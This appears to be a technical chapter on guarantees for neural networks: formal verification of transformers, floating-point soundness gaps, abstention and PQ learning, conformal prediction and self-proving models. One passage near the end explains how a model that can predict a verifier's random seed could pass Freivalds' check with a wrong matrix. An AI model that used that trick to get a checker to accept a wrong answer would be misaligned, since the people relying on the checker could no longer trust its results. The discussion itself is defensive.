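Transformers are harder to verify mainly because of attention. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens, and an operation called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Changing one score therefore changes all of that token's weights.

Suppose three weights must sum to 1 and lie in the ranges [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The lower limits already add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is larger than the second by 0.2. A verifier that uses only the separate ranges can't prove that the first weight is the largest, because those ranges allow the first two to both be 0.5. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that a method that ignores the sum can miss a true property.

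*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the tightest possible bound on a weighted sum of softmax outputs, given only a separate range for each score. In the worst case, every score is at one end of its range. That leaves 2^K combinations for K tokens, but after sorting the tokens by their coefficients in the sum, only K + 1 of them can be the worst. On a small attention network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, using this bound raised the share of images with a proof for pixel changes of 0.03 from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent. In a test on synthetic attention problems, the share with a proof fell from 18.0 per cent with 4 tokens to 0.7 per cent with 16 and zero with 32. Since separate ranges cannot give a tighter bound, further progress needs information about how the scores vary together.

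Zhang and colleagues worked with language models up to GPT-2, including the 124-million-parameter version. Their certificates mostly concern internal behaviour, such as whether an attention head still gives the most weight to the same token when the input changes slightly. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated names. Under a very small perturbation, the certificate held for one head on all 60 test prompts and for the other on 1.7 per cent of them. Inspecting single prompts had not revealed this difference.

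The perturbations change the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, by at most 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different token. Real prompts consist of whole tokens, so the only real prompt in each set is the original, and running a deterministic network once on that prompt already shows its output. The results for several layers or the whole network also depend on an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but these results are not strictly proved because the error term is a sampled estimate.

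None of these methods can verify the shop's assistant. A proof would have to cover many differently worded conversations and replies that take hundreds of steps to generate, and someone would have to write "promises a forbidden refund" as a precise condition on tokens. The shop can use formal verification for the cart, and perhaps for a small classifier that runs alongside the assistant.

### Whether production inputs fall inside the set

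If the network meets its specification everywhere in X, any failure must come from an input outside X. So

failure rate ≤ share of production inputs outside X.

The shop can estimate the share of readings outside the proved limits from its logs, without judging any outputs. If 30,000 randomly chosen readings from the cart all lie within the limits, the rule of three bounds that share, and therefore the failure rate, at 1 in 10,000. The bound is an average and holds only while the traffic stays similar, but a program that checks each reading against the limits during operation can detect when the traffic changes.

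This calculation is useless for local robustness, because almost every new photograph is outside every proved neighbourhood. Two photographs of the same kettle, taken a second apart, will differ by more than one brightness step in at least one pixel. Some proved sets cover only tiny physical movements. In MetaRoom, one of the competition's benchmarks, a robot's camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but a moving robot would leave those sets almost at once.

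Attaching a network that generates images can give more meaningful sets of images. In another benchmark, the inputs are the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A generator turns these into a camera image, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. A range of distances defines a set of images, and α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and disproved 12. However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real photograph with rain on the lens may not be one of them.

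Text raises the same problem. The safeNLP benchmark includes a small classifier that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers reworded each question in many ways, used a language model to convert each version to a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all the results. Across this data set and a medical one, α,β-CROWN proved the classifier correct throughout the box in 418 of 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in the rest.

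If the shop built a similar classifier for refund requests, a customer's new wording could fall outside every box. The boxes also contain points that match no possible sentence, so some counterexamples may never occur. The proof starts from the 30 numbers, so it doesn't cover the language model that produced them.

New inputs fall outside the neighbourhoods, so researchers often report *certified robustness*, the share of test inputs for which the verifier found a proof. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) examined whether a team can expect a similar share on new data. They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and ten on images of the surface of Mars, some of which show frost. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random seeds. They then used α,β-CROWN to verify each network around the same 100 test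 images, for several sizes of neighbourhood.

The digit networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one neighbourhood size, their certified robustness averaged 54.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For the frost networks, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points. This is another case of networks that score alike on the test inputs but behave differently away from them. A certificate applies to only one set of weights, so a team that retrains the network has to repeat the verification.

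Le and Cao tested whether a seed that gives high certified robustness on some images also does so on others. They compared each network's results on the first 50 images with its results on the other 50. The correlation was 96.6 to 98.9 per cent for the digits and 31.1 to 83.4 per cent for the frost images, depending on the size of the neighbourhood. They conclude that choosing the seed with the best certified robustness may not help on unseen data.

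That is a reasonable warning, but the experiment doesn't show that certified robustness collapses on new data. Both halves came from the same test set, so the experiment provides little evidence about a new camera or season. The correlation also measures whether the seeds keep the same ranking across the two halves, and the frost networks may have differed too little to rank reliably. Where the correlation was lowest, their results had a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Chance could account for most of that, since ten identical coins with a 62 per cent chance of heads, each tossed 100 times, would give about 4.9.

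### Input preconditions and operating limits

An engineer can start from the required output and work out which inputs guarantee it, rather than choosing X first and hoping the property holds there. The condition that describes these inputs is called a *precondition*, and the requirement on the output is the *postcondition*.

For the cart, the postcondition is y < 0.3. Working backwards through the last step gives h1 − h2 < 0.3. Where both ReLUs are active, this means −2x2 < 0.3, or x2 > −0.15. So the property holds whenever x1 is at least as large as x2 and −x2, and x2 is above −0.15. This condition covers many more inputs than the original box, and checking it takes a few comparisons.

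*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (2024) describes DeepInfer, a tool that infers conditions on the input by working backwards from the last layer to the first. In larger networks, the exact set of inputs for which the property holds may consist of a huge number of irregular pieces. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) is about learning a compact description of this set instead, which gives a probabilistic guarantee.

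Meeting a precondition guarantees only the postcondition it was derived from. For a network that approves kettle claims, the shop could require confidence above 90 per cent and derive the inputs that produce it. But the network may still make the wrong decision on those inputs, however confident it is. The cart example does not have this problem because its safety limit applies directly to the output.

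An aviation component's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions engineers designed it for, such as ranges of altitude, speed and weather. Ideally, the proved set would contain this whole domain. Collins Aerospace, which wrote a 2023 report on formal methods with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), contributed a realistic test case to the competition, consisting of three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. α,β-CROWN settled all 62 problems, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17. However, two of the three kinds of property apply only around individual test points. The third requires the estimated remaining life to stay within an expected range for all inputs in certain ranges, which is closer to covering an operational design domain.

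A domain condition such as "speed from 0.9 to 1.1" translates directly into a set of inputs, but "dry floor and good lighting" does not define a set of pixel values. The network also receives measurements, which may differ from the true values. If the rails keep the cart within 0.1 metres of the line but the sensor can be wrong by 0.05, the network may receive an offset of −0.15. The steering command is then exactly 0.3, and the specification fails although the cart never left its domain. The engineers therefore need to prove the property for every possible reading.

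A box can also be too large, so that it includes inputs that never occur. If the cart always slows down when it is far from the line, high speed and a large offset never occur together, and a counterexample that combines them would be harmless. Adding that rule to the definition of X may make the property provable, but the proof then relies on the cart always slowing down as assumed.

### Exact and deployed arithmetic

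Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates exactly. The deployed network rounds its numbers, so its output can depend on the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, where the verifier's bounds contain the exact output, from practical soundness, where they contain the deployed system's output.

*On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, a slide presentation by Szász (2025), shows the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic with the sum of 2^53, 1 and 1. The exact total is 2^53 + 2. Just above 2^53, double precision can represent only even numbers, so 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53.

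| Order of addition | Computer's result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 2^53) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

In the first two rows, each 1 is lost to rounding as soon as the computer adds it. The interval method rounds its lower bound down and its upper bound up at every step, so the bounds contain both the exact total and the rounded one. In the last row, the sum 1 + 1 = 2 is kept and no rounding is needed.

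Suppose the verifier adds in the last order and the deployed system adds in the first. Even after allowing for its own rounding, the verifier proves that the total is exactly 2^53 + 2. This is true in exact arithmetic, but the deployed system returns 2^53.

Szász and colleagues found that every verifier they tested could certify a network as having a property that its deployed version lacked. They used networks designed to expose this weakness, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks have the problem. Le and Cao cite some evidence of errors outside these experiments, from a 2025 benchmark for floating-point errors on which 3 per cent of verification tools' verdicts were wrong.

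Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds contain the deployed result if the system always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier uses the same order and precision. Their proof does not cover systems where the order is unknown or changes with the batch size, as it can on a busy server. An engineer who wants to rely on a proof should therefore fix the deployed arithmetic first and then verify that version.

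Adding a safety margin is easier. The competition's organisers treat differences of up to 0.0001 in a network's output as possible numerical error, so proving y < 0.29 for the cart would leave a margin a hundred times that size. But that tolerance is a convention, and a team would need to establish how far its own deployed network's output can differ from the result in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues show that this difference can be arbitrarily large for some networks, so a margin is a weak defence if the network comes from someone the team doesn't trust.

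For a small controller, engineers can also switch to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. Additions then give the same total in any order, as long as no number grows too large to store. Rounding in the other steps has a known limit, which the verifier can include in its bounds.

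## Abstaining or widening the answer on individual inputs

Many production inputs will fall outside any set for which engineers have a proof. The system can then abstain, either by declining to answer or by handing the input to a person or a simpler system. Or it can return a set of possible answers that is likely to contain the right one.

Abstaining and widening the answer both have mathematical guarantees, some of which hold for any network. But most of these guarantees hold only on average across inputs, and for answer sets there is a proof that no method can do much better on every individual input without further assumptions.

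### Refusing inputs from a new distribution

A *selective classifier* has a rule that decides which inputs it will answer. The rule usually refuses an input if a measure of uncertainty is above a threshold. Engineers choose the threshold using test data, so they know the error rate among accepted inputs only for traffic that resembles that data.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, defined a stronger requirement called *PQ learning*. P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q is the distribution in deployment, which can be anything, including one that an attacker designed. The algorithm receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must achieve

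(share of P it refuses) + (share of Q it answers wrongly) ≤ ε.

The definition limits refusals only on P because refusing a large share of Q is sometimes right. For example, a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 had no COVID-19 cases in its training data and may need to refuse many later scans.

The error rate is the share of all new inputs, including the refused ones, that the classifier answers wrongly. If ε is 1 per cent and the classifier answers only 5 per cent of Q, as many as one in five of its answers could be wrong.

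### How Rejectron decides what to refuse

Goldwasser and colleagues also gave an algorithm, Rejectron, that meets this requirement:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same family for another classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. Refuse all inputs on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the inputs that remain, until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new inputs.

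Suppose the shop's kettle claims are valid only for kettles up to a certain age, and a classifier has to learn that limit. In training, all claims for kettles up to 10 months old were valid, all claims for kettles over 20 months old were invalid, and there were none in between. The classifier h puts the limit at 15 months. Of 1,000 new claims, 200 are for kettles aged 12 to 14 months, 3 are for kettles aged 16 to 18 months, and the rest resemble the training claims.

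A limit of 11 months fits the training data equally well but gives a different answer from h on the 200 claims, so Rejectron abstains on claims for kettles aged 11 to 15 months. A limit of 19 months also fits, but its answer differs from h's on only 3 of the 1,000 claims. If ε is 1 per cent, Rejectron stops there and uses h's answers for those three.

The true rule belongs to the family and fits the training data, so it is among the rules the search could have found. If none of those rules disagrees with h on more than 1 per cent of the batch, h is wrong on at most 1 per cent. Rejectron also never refuses a training example, so it will rarely refuse fresh inputs from P. The Detectron test described earlier uses similar disagreements to raise an alarm about a whole batch.

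For future inputs, the guarantee depends on the number n of labelled examples, with an equal number of unlabelled ones, and on the family's *VC dimension* d. This is the largest number of inputs to which the family's classifiers can assign every possible pattern of answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron refuses at most ε* of P and answers at most 2ε* of Q wrongly, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

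A classifier that separates two classes with one flat boundary, using 20 measurements, has VC dimension d = 21. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 4.9 per cent, so the error bound is 9.9 per cent. Halving these figures takes roughly four times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in general, no algorithm can improve on the √(d/n) rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The VC dimension of a neural network typically grows with its number of weights, so the bound for a network with many millions of weights usually exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing.

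The guarantee also assumes that the correct answers follow the same rule before and after the shift, so it would not hold after the change in the shop's return period. Noisy labels weaken it too. If the best classifier in the family is wrong 2 per cent of the time, no algorithm can guarantee that its error rate and refusal rate will both be below √(0.02/8), or 5 per cent.

### Why the algorithm needs to see the new inputs

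Refusing every input whose answer the training data do not determine works for the kettles, where it means refusing ages between 10 and 20 months. But Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that with other families of classifiers this rule can refuse every new input, even when nothing has shifted. For each untested input, a flexible family may contain two classifiers that fit the training data but disagree on that input.

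An algorithm that sees only the training data must therefore answer some inputs it might get wrong, and an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, the simulated attacker took one image that a classifier misread and made 3,000 almost identical copies, which were mixed with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, refused 24 per cent of this mixture and had an error rate of 76.8 per cent. When the added images were instead capital letters, which differ visibly from the lower-case training set, its error rate was 0.8 per cent.

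Each copy looks like an ordinary letter, so the attack shows up only as an unusual cluster in a batch. A simple method related to Rejectron trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and refuses those that look clearly new. It kept errors and unnecessary refusals low in both tests. The method delays decisions because the shop must collect a batch of inputs before it knows which to refuse, but the shop could still use it to review yesterday's decisions.

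### From refusing batches to refusing single inputs

Testable learning, described earlier, accepts or rejects a whole batch. If 10 per cent of this month's claims are unfamiliar, the shop would rather refuse only those claims than the whole month's. In May 2026, Klivans and colleagues proved that refusing batches and refusing single inputs are about equally hard. Their proof shows how to convert any efficient batch method into an efficient method for single inputs.

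If the batch test accepts, its classifier can answer everything. If it rejects, it has told the new inputs apart from the old ones, at least as a group. Imagine starting with a batch of m old inputs and replacing them with new ones, one at a time, until the test changes its verdict. At least one of those replacements must account for 1/m or more of the change, which gives a way to sort single inputs slightly better than chance. The algorithm uses this weak sorter to divide the inputs into regions, runs the batch test again in each region, and continues until every region falls under one of these rules:

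- If the batch test accepts the region, use the classifier it supplies there.
- If the region contains almost only new inputs, refuse them.
- If it contains almost only old inputs, give any answer, because new inputs so rarely land there that mistakes hardly matter.

The last rule is acceptable only because PQ learning counts errors on Q. A shop that still receives the old kinds of claim would have to include them in Q.

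Rejectron isn't efficient in this sense, because it must search for the best-fitting classifier, which is intractable in the worst case even for simple families of classifiers. Goel and colleagues avoided that search in 2024 by assuming a convenient training distribution, as most batch methods do. For flat boundaries and noisy labels, the running time of their method grows as the number of features raised to a power of about 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.1 that power is around 10,000, so the method is efficient only in theory. In practice, engineers would train neural networks to disagree, but they would lose the guarantee because training might not find the worst disagreements.

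### Refusing everything

A system that refuses every input never gives a wrong answer. Does a guarantee about accepted inputs therefore mean anything?

PQ learning rules out this trivial solution by limiting the share of P that can be refused. This also limits the share of new inputs (Q) refused to at most the share of P refused plus the total variation distance between P and Q. For the software company whose customers moved from short questions to agentic tasks, that distance was 0.35, so a PQ learner could refuse slightly more than 35 per cent of the new traffic and still meet the definition. If the shop's assistant refused that share, staff would have to handle about 350,000 of its conversations a month.

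Kalai and Kanade put a price on abstaining. Suppose a wrong decision on a claim costs the shop £40 and a staff review costs £2, or 0.05 of an error. Their algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training data and chooses its refusals to minimise the worst cost that any of them could imply. Its expected cost per input, measured in errors, is at most

0.05 × (total variation distance) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

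With a distance of 0.1, and the same d and n as before, the bound is 0.0059 errors, or about 24p per claim. Refusing everything would cost £2. With no shift, the bound falls to 0.09 per cent, far below the figures for Rejectron, because the algorithm no longer has to limit refusals on P separately. The price set for a refusal has to be realistic, though, because a warehouse cart can stop with little disruption but an aircraft's collision warning system can't safely stay silent.

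In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extended Rejectron to agents that learn by copying an expert. Their method also trains several other policies that fit the same demonstrations. The agent hands over to the expert when one of these policies disagrees with it. If the policies choose actions at random, the agent hands over when small disagreements add up to a set limit. The researchers tested a practical approximation in five simulated tasks where the new environment behaved differently, for example with a heavier pendulum. The table shows how much of the performance gap between the agent and the expert the handovers closed, and how often the agent handed over in its familiar environment.

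| Task | Gap closed in the new environment | Handovers in the familiar one |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | 51% | 1.6% |

The agent clearly did not succeed by stopping everywhere. But the method doesn't limit how often the agent hands over to the expert in the new environment, and a large shift can make it do so in nearly every episode. The carefully chosen set of policies clearly beat a random set of the same size only in Pendulum. When the walking robot received a single shove at the start, the method closed none of the gap, because the later states looked familiar.

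### Returning a set of answers

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, keeps answering but makes the answer less precise where necessary. Suppose the shop has a small network that predicts how many days a returned parcel will take to reach the warehouse. The most common version, split conformal prediction, turns each prediction into an interval:

1. Train the network on part of the data, and set aside n other examples for calibration.
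2. Give each calibration example a score that measures how wrong the network was. Here the score is the size of the error in days.
3. Choose a target coverage 1 − α, where *coverage* is the probability that the set contains the right answer. Let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and find the kth smallest score.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score would be no larger than that.

With nine calibration parcels, the errors in order might be

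0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4 days.

For 80 per cent coverage, k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 1.6. If the network predicts 5 days for the next parcel, the interval is 3.4 to 6.6 days.

To see why this works, add the next parcel's unknown error to the list. If the ten parcels are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It has one of the lowest eight ranks with probability 8/10, and in exactly those cases it is at most 1.6. The same argument gives

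1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit requires that no two scores are equal. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how good it is. A bad network simply gets wide intervals.

The size of the calibration set limits how high the coverage target can be. For 95 per cent coverage, k would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so the interval is infinite. A finite interval needs at least 19 examples for 95 per cent coverage and at least 9,999 for 99.99 per cent.

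The coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the shop has only one. With nine parcels and a 90 per cent target, the interval extends 2.4 days each way, which is the largest calibration error. It will cover fewer than 80 per cent of later parcels if all nine calibration errors are among the smallest 80 per cent of all errors. The probability of this is 0.8^9, or 13 per cent. With 1,000 calibration examples, coverage would usually be within two percentage points of the target.

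The method also works for decisions. Suppose a network gives a kettle claim a 60 per cent probability for "approve" and 40 per cent for "refuse". If the score is 1 minus the probability of the right decision, and calibration gives a threshold of 0.7, the set contains every decision with a probability of at least 30 per cent. The set for this claim contains both decisions, which amounts to abstaining, while the set for a claim with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent contains only "approve".

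Sets that contain both decisions always include the correct one, so all the errors occur on claims with a single decision. If 40 per cent of claims get both decisions and overall coverage is 90 per cent, then 10/60, or about 17 per cent, of the single decisions are wrong. A shop that acts automatically on single decisions should therefore measure their error rate directly.

### Why coverage can't hold for every input

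Average coverage can hide large differences between inputs, just as an average failure rate can. If coverage is 96 per cent on nine-tenths of inputs and 36 per cent on the rest, the average is

0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 36% = 90%.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a clinic whose predictions are right for 95 per cent of patients on average but never for patients under 25. Those patients need a guarantee that holds for their particular inputs.

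Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method uses a finite number of examples and guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input x, for every possible distribution. Then, whatever the actual distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every x, except at values of x that have a positive probability of occurring exactly.

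The calibration data almost certainly contain no parcel with exactly the same features x as a new parcel, and probably none from a small enough neighbourhood of x. Parcels in that neighbourhood might take 3 days or 300, and the calibration data would look the same. To be safe in every case, the method must include each number of days with a probability of about 1 − α, which makes the average length infinite.

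The exception is for inputs that recur exactly. For the alarm with 20 yes-or-no sensors, engineers could collect many cases of one common sensor pattern and calibrate on those alone. For other inputs, they need an assumption, such as that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Even then, coverage at each input is approximate and improves only as the data grow. Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) recommends aiming for this kind of approximate validity.

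Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee, which requires 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude method achieves this by raising average coverage to 99.5 per cent. Misses then make up 0.5 per cent of all cases, so even if they all fell within one tenth of the population, that group's miss rate would be only 5 per cent. The researchers proved that no method can do much better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of at least that size.

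How much wider the intervals must be for higher coverage depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve, intervals for 99.5 per cent coverage are about 43 per cent wider than those for 95 per cent, which a shop might accept. If a few parcels get lost for months, the intervals could be many times as wide.

### Chosen groups and changing inputs

Much better results are possible if engineers choose the groups in advance. For groups that don't overlap, they can calibrate each one separately. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle groups that do overlap, such as rural addresses and heavy parcels. They replace the single threshold with one that depends on which groups the input belongs to, and fit the adjustments for all the groups together. Each group's coverage is then at least 1 − α and, for continuous scores,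 at most

1 − α + (number of groups)/((n + 1) × (group's share of inputs)).

With 20 groups, 9,999 calibration examples and a 90 per cent target, a group with 5 per cent of the inputs has coverage between 90 and 94 per cent. A group as rare as the shop's voucher customers, at 60 in a million, would probably have no calibration examples. Its coverage would still be at least 90 per cent, but only because the method could return an infinite interval. The method also doesn't guarantee coverage for a group that nobody thought to list.

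If the mix of inputs changes, the calibration parcels are no longer exchangeable with the new ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this with the importance weights described earlier. Suppose three of the nine calibration parcels came from rural addresses, with errors of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.4 days, and the rural share of returns then rises from one third to two thirds. Each rural parcel gets a weight of 2 and each urban one a weight of 0.5, for a total of 9. If the next parcel is rural, its own weight of 2 brings the total to 11. The threshold must cover 80 per cent of that, or 8.8. Parcels with errors up to 1.6 days have a combined weight of only 7, so the threshold rises to 2.4 days.

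Tibshirani and colleagues tested the correction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Average coverage was 90.2 per cent without a shift, 82.2 per cent under an artificial shift and 90.8 per cent after reweighting. The reweighted results varied more from trial to trial because the effective sample size was smaller. The researchers knew the exact weights because they had created the shift, whereas a shop would have to estimate them. The correction also works only for covariate shift.

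Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid assumptions about the shift by adjusting the intervals as outcomes arrive. After each prediction, they update the miss rate used to set the next interval:

α_next = α_now + γ(α − miss),

where α is the target miss rate and "miss" is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10 per cent and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the setting by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.05 points. Nine successes cancel one miss.

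If the method starts from 10 per cent, its average miss rate over T predictions is guaranteed to be within 181/T of the target, whatever the data. That bound falls to one percentage point after 18,100 predictions. A warehouse that receives 1,000 parcels a day would reach that number in under three weeks, but a daily forecast would take about 50 years. Gibbs and Candès found much faster adaptation in practice. When they forecast the volatility of 12 stocks, the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90 per cent coverage over two-year windows, while fixed intervals failed badly on some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

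The guarantee applies only to average coverage over time. Intervals that were infinite on nine days out of ten and empty on the tenth would also give 90 per cent coverage. The method also needs the outcome of each prediction soon afterwards.

### Language models

Conformal prediction is harder to apply to free text, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways and nobody can list all the possible replies. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) builds the prediction set from answers the model has given. The method samples several answers to a question and ranks them. The calibration score is the rank of the acceptable answer, so a threshold of 2 means returning the top two.

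On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, these sets contained an acceptable answer 95.6 per cent of the time, against a target of 90 per cent. Coverage exceeded the target because of ties. If the top answer is right on 95 per cent of the calibration questions, returning only that answer already gives 95 per cent coverage, and no non-empty set is smaller.

If the model never produces an acceptable answer, no set of its samples can contain one. The guarantee is therefore that the deployed system either returns a set containing an acceptable answer or abstains. A system that always abstained would also meet this guarantee, so a coverage figure means little without the abstention rate.

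*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports how much abstaining helps when a model returns one answer or none. It compares two measures of confidence, the average likelihood of the answer's tokens and the model's own verification of its answer. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had these results:

| Measure of confidence | Error rate when answering 80% of questions | Share answered with errors held to 10% |
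|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 36.9% | 0.9% |
| Self-verification | 27.1% | 46.3% |

The model had to refuse nearly all the questions with the first measure, and more than half with the second, to hold errors to 10 per cent. When it answered 80 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-verification lowered the error rate only from 44.4 to 39.5 per cent, while using the total likelihood of the answer lowered it to 37.5 per cent. Larger models should be able to answer more questions at the same error rate, but the best measure of confidence may again differ between tasks.

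These are measurements on two benchmarks, with no guarantee for other questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) similarly tunes its thresholds on held-out data and does not claim that its error rates would hold under a shift. Some methods give guarantees for exchangeable data, but engineers need to check which rate each method controls. According to *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026), one earlier method limits the probability that the model answers and is wrong, as PQ learning does. The paper's method aims to limit the error rate among the answers given, which matters more to a customer who has received an answer.

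The shop's assistant can't usefully reply that a customer may or may not be owed a refund, so it would have to abstain and pass the conversation to staff. The shop could choose a confidence threshold on one set of conversations, then apply the rule of three to fresh ones to bound the failure rate among the questions the assistant answers. The bound would not hold if the shop used the same conversations for both steps. Voucher customers could still get false promises, because the assistant may be as confident about vouchers as about everything else.

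## Checking each answer instead of the model

The proofs described earlier cover only a chosen set of inputs, and the guarantee from conformal prediction holds only on average. For some tasks, a user can verify a single answer without knowing anything about the model. The model supplies evidence along with its answer, and a small trusted program, the checker, uses that evidence to accept or reject the answer. A sound checker rejects a wrong answer even if the input is unlike anything in the tests and the decoder picked the tokens at random.

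### A certificate for one answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, the largest whole number that divides both. The model answers 6 and supplies two more numbers, −1 and 3. The checker confirms that

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6

and that 6 divides both 84 and 30.

This proves that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. Any number that divides both also divides every sum of their multiples, including 6. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 6, and 6 divides both numbers.

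Both parts of the check are necessary. If the model answers 3, which divides both 84 and 30, it can't complete the equation, because 84a + 30b is a multiple of 6 for all whole numbers a and b. If it answers 12, it can complete the equation with 84 × (−2) + 30 × 6 = 12, but 12 doesn't divide 30.

The checker does two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, and does not use the model's weights. A batching effect or a routing error could make the model give more wrong answers, but could not make the checker accept one. The engineers only have to make sure that the checker works and receives the question the user asked.

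### Self-proving models

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model *self-proving* if it usually convinces a checker of this kind, which they call a verifier. The verifier may question the model over several rounds before it decides. It must meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** for every input, an honest prover exists that always convinces the verifier of the right answer.
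- **Soundness:** for every input, every wrong answer and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most s.

The prover is whatever supplies the answer and the evidence. Soundness must hold even against a prover with access to the verifier's code and unlimited computing power. For the greatest common divisor, the soundness error s is zero.

The guarantee about the model itself holds only on average. A model's *verifiability* is the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which it convinces the verifier. If the inputs change after testing, verifiability may fall. The user will then see more rejections, but the verifier will still accept at most a share s of the wrong answers.

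Some verifiers have a small positive s because their checks use random choices. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) mentions Freivalds' check, which tests whether a matrix C is the product of two others, A and B. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, multiplying A by B the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier instead picks a random column r of zeros and ones, computes A(Br) and Cr, and compares them, which takes three million. If C is wrong, the two results match with probability at most one half. After 20 checks with fresh random columns, a wrong C has less than one chance in a million of passing them all.

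If engineers fix the verifier's random seed and the model can compute r, the model can change any entry of C that r multiplies by zero and still pass the check. The verifier should therefore choose its random numbers after the model has committed to an answer. It can then log the seed so that an engineer can still repeat the check.

### Training a model to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues describe two training methods. *Transcript learning* trains the model to imitate examples in which the verifier accepted a correct answer and its evidence. An extension of Euclid's algorithm produces these examples for common divisors. *Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* needs no examples. The model generates its own answers and evidence, the verifier checks them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes.

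They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, then tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers the verifier accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | No proofs |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

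In the last row, the training examples included the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm. The model also proved answers for pairs on which the algorithm needs more steps than the examples showed, so it did more than copy those steps. Verifier feedback took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning.

The model trained on answers alone made the fewest mistakes, about 2 in 1,000, but a user could not tell which answers were wrong. The model in the last row made 14 mistakes, and the verifier rejected all of them. The verifier also rejected 26 correct answers that came with faulty evidence. A user can ask again after a rejection, but this helps only if the model samples its replies, since a deterministic model will return the same faulty evidence.

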